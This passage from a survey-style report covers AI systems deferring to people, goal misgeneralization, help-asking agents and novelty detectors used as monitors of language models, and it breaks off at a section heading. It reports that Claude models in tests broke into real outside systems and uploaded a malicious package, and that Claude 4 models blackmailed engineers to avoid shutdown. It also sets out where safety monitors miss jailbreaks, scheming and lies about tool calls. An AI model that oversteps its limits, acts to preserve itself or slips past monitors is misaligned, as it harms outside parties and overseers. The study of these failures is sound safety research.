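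Handing over the whole decision can also waste information. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) give an example with four equally likely diagnoses, each corresponding to a different combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model has the first fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the doctor has the second from talking to the patient. Each can only narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities, so accuracy is 50% whoever decides. If the doctor gives the model the second fact, the model can always identify the diagnosis. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a second model that uses the human's information, and ask for that information where it should help most. In a novel case, however, the second model may be as unreliable as the first, and it may be better to give the model's information to the doctor.

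A case that is unfamiliar to the model may be routine for a person. Any radiologist can recognise a foot, and many will know diseases missing from the model's training data. But a disease that is new to medicine is new to the radiologist too. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being right about such a case and the radiologist 40%. If a referral costs £5 and a mistake £20, acting costs £16 on average and referring costs £17, so under the cost rule the model should act, although it will probably be wrong. If the hospital could instead postpone treatment and order more tests for a total of £8, that would be better than either. The cost rule needs this third option whenever neither the model nor the person is likely to be right.

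Safety engineers plan such options before they deploy an autonomous system. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual framework, a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe under specified operating conditions, called the operational design domain. Engineers derive safety requirements for each component and test whether it meets them. They also install monitors that check during use whether the system is still within its domain, since the safety argument doesn't hold outside it.

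A plan for responding to alerts sets out what the system does immediately, how engineers assess the alert and how they fix the cause. The system may immediately call a human operator or switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance. Different alerts can require different responses, because a car may be able to read a blurred road sign as it gets closer but will still not recognise a new kind of sign. Afterwards, engineers can add the new example to the training data, but they then have to update the safety case too.

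The fallback matters most when there is no time to wait for an answer. Hodge and colleagues describe a design in which software calculates which states the system could reach in the next few moments and passes control to a simpler safety controller if any might be dangerous. But a fallback can fail in a situation its designers did not foresee. For example, stopping is usually safe for a car, but not on a railway crossing. FORTRESS, a method for mobile robots, generates new fallback plans as the robot moves and accepts a plan as safe if it avoids known failure states, so it doesn't account for kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

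## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar environments

An X-ray classifier processes each image separately. An agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, takes a series of actions, and each action affects the situations the agent faces next. A referral can therefore come too late to prevent harm, for example if a delivery robot asks for help only after it has driven into a canal.

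### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player jumps over gaps and dodges enemies to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still clearing gaps and avoiding enemies.

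This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal. Reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent could not learn from training which one was the goal.

Competence can make an agent's mistakes in an unfamiliar environment more harmful. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and its reward became strongly negative. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

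More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training methods that make an agent practise more on such levels, which also helped in some cases. But designers have to anticipate that the coin might move in order to include a few of these levels, whereas asking for help is meant for changes that nobody anticipated.

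### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with the coin at the far right and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 test levels with random coin positions. At each step, it could act alone or ask the expert to choose its action.

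Five of the triggers they tested measure the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The agent draws each action at random from its network's softmax probabilities. Four triggers fire when one of these values is too low: the highest probability, the highest logit, or the probability or logit of the action drawn. The fifth fires when the entropy of the probabilities is too high. The researchers set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, with a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent asks for help when that probability is lower than it was on 80% of training steps.

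They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere. A new observation's distance from the centre is its novelty score. One version used the raw screen image, and another used the features in the agent's second-to-last layer.

An agent can score higher with any trigger by asking for help more often, so Trinh and colleagues compared the methods at equal help rates (the share of steps on which the agent asks).

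All five uncertainty triggers did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. A threshold at a given percentile of the training values also produced almost exactly that percentage of requests on the test levels, so overall the agent was about as uncertain on the test levels as on the training levels.

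Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the uncertainty triggers when it used the agent's features, but only barely when it used raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Even with the features, the researchers found no link between its requests for help and the appearance of the coin.

Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, significantly outperformed the uncertainty triggers and roughly matched the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because random requests also come early in a level. If the probability is 10%, the agent has an 88% chance of asking at least once in any 20 steps, so it often gets help before it passes the coin. The detector's success therefore does not show that it detected anything unfamiliar.

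To find out how well a trigger could perform, the researchers trained two more directly on the test environment, something engineers could not normally do. With the trigger that used raw images, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the trigger that used the agent's features, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second trigger had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was. Both scored far higher than any other method, and higher than the expert playing alone, so a trigger can score very well without detecting what has changed.

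Trinh and colleagues infer from the triggers' behaviour that the agent's features do not represent the coin, much as a classifier can discard distinctions its labels do not require. Langosco and colleagues had similar evidence, since the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to their agent's estimates of future reward. But their agents still missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so some trace of it may survive in the features.

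Benjamin Plaut, who co-wrote the study, describes a later version of the experiment in a research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026). Once the agent asks for help in this version, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level. The best triggers were the highest action probability and random requests at each step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble-based method did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether the expert should play it.

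Asking for help at random works here because the agent loses nothing by running to the wall. If the chance of asking is 5% per step, the expert has taken over by step 20 in 64% of runs and by step 50 in 92%. The agent therefore seldom asks if it finds the coin quickly, but has almost certainly asked if it is still searching after a long time. Plaut points out that random requests would not help if reaching the wrong goal were harmful in itself, and suggests testing a version in which reaching that goal kills the agent.

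### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "Yield and Request Control". Three are grid mazes from MiniGrid, eleven are video games from Procgen, including CoinRun, and five are robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. The test tasks differ from the training tasks by having, for example, a larger maze, a harder level or new block colours. At each step, a rule decides whether the agent or an expert acts, so the agent can regain control after the expert takes over.

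The benchmark subtracts a penalty for every step the expert takes. At the highest penalty, leaving the whole task to the expert earns about zero on average. A method's score combines its results at several penalty sizes, because users will value an expert's time differently.

Engineers have to choose a threshold for asking for help without access to the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulate both by training a deliberately weak agent and letting the normal agent act as its expert on the training tasks. They then use whichever threshold works best in the simulation. Methods that chose thresholds this way had the top score in 14 of the 19 environments. The procedure requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will perform on the test tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak agent.

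None of the 23 methods compared came first in more than three environments, and random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks. This comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD, which ran with default settings. The paper also describes it as calling the expert when the anomaly score is below the threshold, the reverse of the usual rule. If the program did work this way and the description isn't a mistake, Deep SVDD triggered requests for help with the most familiar observations.

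Choosing a better threshold by using the real expert and test tasks hardly changed most results, though CoinRun was an exception. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a trigger on the test tasks, performance improved substantially in 10 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. In 15 of the 19 environments, the trained triggers also did better with raw observations than with the agent's internal representations alone, as in the CoinRun study.

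### Guarantees for an agent with a mentor

Many real-world mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can only learn which is which by trying one, and by then the result is permanent. The paper's solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in its current situation.

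Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$, which is the mentor's action $\pi^m(x_t)$ if it asks. Write $\mu_t(x, y)$ for the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is the product of these chances, and the agent's regret is how far its product falls below the mentor's:

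$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$.

The product is a demanding measure. If every action is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%.

The agent never observes these chances, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. The theory assumes what Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization, which means that for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

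$\left| \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x')) \right| \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$.

In other words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do now. If $L$ is 0.1 and the situations are 0.2 apart, copying the earlier action reduces safety by at most 2 percentage points. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help when its situation is too far from those it knows, so it has a built-in novelty detector based on distance.

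Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They show that if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent's total regret and its rate of requests both approach zero as $T$ grows.

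The number of requests can still grow forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. If it grew with the square root of $T$, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the share of steps on which it asks would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects. Total regret is now the gap between the agent's and the mentor's rewards. Both total regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than $T$. But learning can be extremely slow. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the bound on total regret grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on average regret per step then takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps, or 16 times as many for $n = 1$ and about 4 million times as many for $n =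 10$.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) had earlier used Bayesian inference instead of distances. Their agent starts with a set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that the set has to include the true world or something close to it, and that the updates are often too hard to compute. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues add that Cohen and Hutter's guarantee on reward covers only how well the agent does from the situation its earlier actions have put it in. An agent whose actions have already led to permanently low reward therefore counts as successful, because nothing it could do afterwards would earn more.

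The distance-based guarantee has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In an example from Plaut's agenda, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the difference in size would be a poor measure of similarity. The CoinRun agent's features seem to have the same fault, since two screens that differ only in the position of the coin may have nearly identical features but require different actions.

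### The case for asking

Plaut argues that agents should ask for help because the alternatives are worse. Training cannot cover every situation, partly because the world changes afterwards, and an agent cannot always work out the right action from its training. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a clear worktop and later finds a vase in its way. Its training is equally compatible with breaking the vase and protecting it, so the robot needs more information. Constant supervision could supply that information, but it requires one person per system, and people may be too slow to check each action in advance. If agents ask only when they are uncertain, one person can supervise many of them.

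One objection is that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty to avoid being corrected. Plaut accepts this but says the approach is meant for training agents, not for catching misaligned ones after deployment. Designers could make an agent uncertain about its own objective, as inverse reward design does, so that it has a reason to ask for help. A more basic difficulty is that the CoinRun agent seldom asked when the coin came into view, because it was not uncertain about what to do.

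If no mentor is available, an agent can stop instead. Plaut reports an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) in which 12 language models worked through 144 simulated tasks using software tools, and another model rated their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment does not show whether the option to quit caused the improvement or whether any reminder about safety would have had the same effect.

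### Noticing without stopping

An agent may recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and still not stop. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Each model had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The tests involved no OOD detector, but the models had plenty of evidence that their environment differed from what they had been told.

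Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning during the incident mostly described the internet as simulated, and it clearly judged the system to be real for only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic later showed the tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system.

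Anthropic then replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload and added hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of the task's limits quickly lost their effect. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

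Replays start from a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, which could encourage the model to take more of them. In a separate simulation that started from scratch, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. In replays, the model continued to access the company's systems 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when given further evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. A novelty alert that reported only an unfamiliar system would have given this model no new information.

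An internal research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Anthropic also gave the model a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays from the moment its original target went offline, the model used the command every time, within four turns.

In its test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a command to abort the task. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's computer.

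## Novelty detectors as monitors of language models

In the cybersecurity incidents, the models had to detect that something was wrong. A separate monitor could instead score each conversation or agent run and send the unusual ones to a person. For an X-ray classifier, "unusual" means unlike its training images, but a language model is trained in several stages, and text that resembles the data from one stage can be unlike the data from another.

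### What counts as familiar

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from much of the written record. This text covers nearly all topics and styles and includes plenty of fraud, abuse and deceit, so a conversation that resembles it is not necessarily acceptable. Safety training comes later and uses a far smaller set of examples to teach the model how to behave. Once the model is in use, new conversations can also be compared with its normal work, such as the requests and tools of one company's customer service.

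*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 models acting as agents in fictional test scenarios sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Pretraining data contain many stories about AI systems that behave badly, but nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think the models reverted to the behaviour that pretraining had associated with an AI in such a story. Adding tool definitions to the safety training made the blackmail much rarer, even though the tools were not useful for the tasks. A novelty detector based on pretraining data might have rated the scenarios as familiar. One based on the safety training could have flagged them, but it might also have flagged harmless uses of tools.

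A score can also combine two of these standards. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a pretrained model with a version fine-tuned on the familiar data:

$s(x) = \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x) - \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)$.

This is a likelihood ratio with pretraining as the background model, so engineers do not have to damage any training data to get one.

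As with images, text that differs only slightly from the familiar data is harder to detect. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, all of them detected very different text almost perfectly, but only the largest did well on text similar to the familiar data.

### Perplexity and activations

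A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicted a text of $T$ tokens:

$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$.

A detector can use perplexity as its novelty score. Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the last probability had been 1/2,048, the perplexity would have been 16.

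Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found perplexity poorly suited to detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and measured the perplexity of its summaries. This separated Reddit stories from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.909, but for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail the AUROC was 0.424, worse than guessing. A model can be confident in a summary unrelated to the article, and for some CNN articles the whole summary was "All images are copyrighted".

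The Mahalanobis distance did much better, with an AUROC of 0.944 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Engineers run familiar texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes for each token. They reduce each text to one list of numbers, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking only the last token. They then measure how far a new text's list is from the average for all the familiar texts, instead of using a separate average for each class.

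### The MOOD benchmark

Many AI systems have a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether novelty detectors can catch failures that a guard model misses. Existing guard models have been trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find one that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own guard model on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested it on those seven. They call the benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

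Four of the seven involve unfamiliar prompts: jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), false claims about tool calls, hidden tool use, and insecure code. The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual answers, in which the assistant schemes against the user, flatters the user to an extreme, or tries to control what the user does.

The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe, familiar conversations. The combined monitors add a weighted novelty score to the guard model's score. The researchers chose the weight without using unfamiliar data, taking the largest one that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

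| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
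| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar kinds. On the seven unseen kinds alone, the guard model had a recall of 31.3% by itself, 38.1% with the Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both detectors, so the best monitor missed about three in five. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.5%, no combination improved average recall by more than 2.3 percentage points.

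None of the methods Feng and colleagues tested reached 20% on either kind of tool deception or on insecure code. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were always labelled safe. In one test conversation, a call failed and the assistant told the user it had worked. The guard model had apparently learned that tool calls are safe, so it did not flag the lie.

The Mahalanobis detector used the guard model's own activations. In one of the larger guard models, activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and activations for many unseen failures lay close to that line. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network had collapsed distinctions its training did not require, as the image classifier did with cats and dogs. Adding the detector improved detection most, in relative terms, for the failures furthest from the line, such as insecure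 code, but detection of these had started near zero.

An ensemble of five guard models had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly worse than a single model, because their scores were highly correlated. Using a larger guard model helped more than using an ensemble. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 32 billion parameters reached 36.0%, but one with only 1.5 billion reached 36.7% when combined with both detectors. But in the Gemma family, adding both detectors to the largest guard model raised recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect they trained this model poorly.

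Training on related failures can help more than a novelty detector. When Feng and colleagues added the other six unseen kinds of failure to the training data, the Gemma 2 9B guard model's recall rose to 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool use, but was still only 1.9% on insecure code. The two kinds of tool deception are similar, so part of the improvement came from training on one and testing on the other. Engineers can get this benefit only if they have anticipated a failure similar to the new one.

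### How averaging hides a short anomaly

Perplexity averages over every token, so a few strange tokens make little difference in a long conversation. In the four-token example, one very unlikely token raised the perplexity from 4 to 16. The same change in a 400-token conversation would raise the perplexity only from 4 to 4.06, well within the normal variation between conversations. If 100 of the 400 tokens were each 16 times less likely, the perplexity would double to 8.

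Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in individual tokens. Many words in an extremely flattering answer were improbable, which raised the average, but only a few were improbable in a conversation with a false claim about a tool call. For example, "Your playlist has been created" is an ordinary sentence, and it is a lie only because the tool has just returned an error.

Averaging activations has a similar drawback. With the Mahalanobis distance, the combined monitor's average recall was 39.3% when the researchers averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens and 44.8% when they used only the last token's. In this type of model, the last token's activations can draw on the whole conversation, and the guard model uses them to classify it. Advani (2026) reports in *Trajectory Guard* that averaging also dilutes unusual steps in an agent's plan.

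A monitor can instead use the highest score of any token or step, but false alarms then become more likely as conversations get longer. Suppose each token of a harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A 400-token conversation then has a 33% chance of a false alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, engineers would have to raise the threshold until only about one token in 40,000 exceeded it, and a mildly strange passage would no longer trigger an alarm.

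### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often the monitors flag harmless novelty. They kept the same thresholds, at which each monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. One monitor in the table uses an uncertainty score, which is a language model's rating of how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable.

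| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With uncertainty score | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis and perplexity | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector worked as designed when it flagged Swahili, which was absent from its training data. But a service that used it as a referral trigger would send almost every Swahili speaker's conversation to a reviewer to gain six percentage points of recall. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the training data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

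The distance formula may explain why so few examples can be enough. Suppose engineers fit the detector to 40,000 conversations, none of them in Swahili, and Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations from the average in one direction. That direction adds 10,000 to their squared distance. If 20 of the 40,000 were in Swahili, the variance in that direction would rise from 1 to about 6, and the contribution would fall to about 1,700. The detector would then be less sensitive to anything else that differs in the same direction, harmless or not.

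The repair depends on somebody noticing the false alarms and checking that the conversations are harmless. The chosen examples must also resemble future ones, which was easy to arrange here because the same translation process could produce both. Harmful conversations in Swahili must still trigger an alarm, but the unchanged recall does not test this because the benchmark has no separate set of them. Engineers would have to repeat the repair for each new language, file format or tool, and until they did, people would have to review nearly all the harmless cases of that kind.

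### Unusual prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built without harmful examples. It represents about 40,000 safe English prompts with three embedding networks, which convert text to lists of numbers, and scores a new prompt by its position among its nearest neighbours. One of the detector's two versions separated six collections of toxic or hateful text from safe prompts with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99. The two versions reached only 0.58 and 0.68 on XSTest, where many harmful requests are worded much like harmless ones. To catch 95% of the harmful requests in XSTest, either version would have to flag more than 80% of safe prompts.

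Their detector also gave stable results in more than 14 languages, which seems to contradict the Swahili result. On one collection of toxic prompts, one version's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages. However, the safe prompts in these comparisons came from the researchers' own collection, which they describe as English. A detector that flagged every non-English prompt would also score well on this test, so the test does not show how many harmless German or Japanese prompts the detector would flag. Language cannot fully explain the high scores, because the AUROC was just as high for toxic prompts in English.

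Detectors can also rely on superficial clues. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name such as Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained one such as Bob. They trained detectors only on activations from easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could recognise when the model was using the faulty rule on harder questions. With one name per behaviour, a detector could succeed by recognising the name, and detection usually became harder with 16 names per behaviour.

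One detector, which could also learn from unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on a Mistral model but 0.79 on a Llama model. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes decisions.

Other researchers use novelty scores to look for errors in a model's answers. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of each next token as a classification. They report that adapted OOD detectors accurately find hallucinations, or made-up claims, in reasoning tasks.

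### Agents that operate screens

*GEM* (Wu, Cheng et al., 2025) tested detectors on agents that carry out instructions on phones, computers and websites. An agent might, for example, reset a phone while trying to follow an instruction that requires an app the phone does not have. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar tasks, the best standard detector on each type of device still accepted 32% to 49% of unfamiliar ones.

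Their own method measures how far each training input lies from the average and groups these distances into clusters. It flags a new input whose distance falls outside every cluster, even if the input is unusually close to the average. Its accuracy was between 90% and 100% on eight datasets, but on smartphone tasks it fell to 33% or less with four of the nine networks tested. The system sends referrals to a more capable model in the cloud instead of a person, and doing so improved the success rate per step by 9.4%.

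### Agent runs that fail

An agent can also fail at a familiar task. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied airline and retail customer-service agents that sometimes left a task unfinished without any error message. Their monitor learns only from successful runs. It measures how far the agent's activations at each step are from the average for successful runs, and uses the largest distance as the score for the whole run.

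The monitor's AUROC was 0.787, but it fell to 0.679 after correcting for transcript length. Step count alone gave 0.716. A language model asked to judge whether each run had failed did no better than chance. Many failed runs ended with the agent handing the task to a human, so an unnecessary referral can be the failure that a monitor has to detect.

Precision, the share of alerts that are real failures, is low when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculated it for a version that also uses tool errors and the text of the run, with the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs. Precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first, not to replace review.

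A monitor that learns from successful runs also depends on the agent that produced them. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors on an agent's outputs, token probabilities and tool use during healthy runs. When Dubey moved the main monitor from a Qwen agent to a Llama agent doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.527 and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A company that replaces its model may therefore have to collect new healthy runs before its monitor works again.

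Dubey had deliberately introduced most of the failures in these tests. On failures that arose naturally, the monitors ranked runs no better than chance without recalibration, and they caught one of three fabrications. That sample is very small, but it suggests that results on artificial failures can be too optimistic. *TrajAD* (2026) also trains its detector on artificial failures, made by altering successful runs.

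The definition of an anomaly matters too. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) counts a run as anomalous if it departs from a path set by an expert, uses any agent or tool more than once, or produces an error. An agent that solves a task in a new way would therefore count as a failure.

Fixed checks can work better than novelty scores when engineers know what a correct run must contain. Dubey's checks recalculate the agent's totals from its tool results. They caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the novelty monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%.

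## Whether statistical novelty tracks ethical novelty

Novelty detectors compare an input with a training set, so they can pick out a new moral question only if the question makes the input look unusual.

Ventilators raised such a question in the 1950s. In 1954 Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, examined a comatose patient on a ventilator after a massive brain haemorrhage. The patient had a heartbeat but no reflexes, unaided breathing or electrical activity in the brain. Schwab asked, "Is this patient alive or dead?" (De Georgia, 2014, *History of brain death as death*). He and his colleagues decided that the patient was dead and turned off the ventilator.

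### What makes a situation ethically new

A situation is ethically novel if it has a morally relevant feature, or combination of features, that settled cases lacked, so that those cases do not decide it. Before ventilators, the heart and the brain always failed within minutes of each other, because each depends on the other. Ventilators separated the two failures for the first time, as Clinton (2025) explains in *Defining Death Anew*. Until then, "a person is dead when the heart stops" and "a person is dead when the brain stops" had given the same answer, so no earlier case could show which rule applied to Schwab's patient. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's training levels did not determine its goal.

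Long-contested ethical questions differ from novel ones. People have argued for centuries about whether a doctor may end the life of a dying patient who asks for it. They know the relevant considerations, such as suffering, consent and the prohibition on killing, but disagree about how to weigh them. Another such request adds no new consideration. A system may still have good reason to refer it to a human, though that reason is closer to ambiguity than to novelty.

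A new question can become contested. According to *Death pluralism*, at least 83 countries now have protocols for declaring death from the loss of brain function. Philosophers and doctors still dispute whether that loss is death, and Clinton reports that an attempt to revise the model US law on death stalled in 2023 for lack of agreement.

Statistical and ethical novelty can occur together or separately. For example, an input can be unusual without raising any moral question when a new device records an ordinary patient.

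| | Ethically settled | Ethically novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistically familiar** | A routine patient on the usual monitor | A patient in 1967 with normal vital signs and no brain function, on a monitor that records only vital signs |
| **Statistically novel** | A routine patient on an unfamiliar monitor | Schwab's patient in 1954, with a record that includes the lack of brain activity |

A detector correctly accepts the routine patient with the usual monitor and correctly refers Schwab's patient. It wrongly refers the case with the unfamiliar monitor and fails to refer the patient from 1967.

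People can miss ethical novelty too. In 1957 Bruno Haid, head of anaesthesia at a surgical clinic in Innsbruck, recognised that resuscitation raised new questions and put three of them to Pope Pius XII. In a speech, *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica* (1957), the Pope said that doctors need not continue extraordinary treatment indefinitely in hopeless cases, but that the Church was not competent to determine the moment of death.

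A year later, the Supreme Court of Arkansas treated the same question as settled. A car crash had killed a man at once and left his wife in a coma for 17 days before she died, and a petitioner offered medical evidence that the two had died at the same moment. The court dismissed the petition without considering the evidence. It held that everyone knows an unconscious person who is breathing is not dead, so a referral to that court would have produced the old answer.

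### Two patients and four detectors

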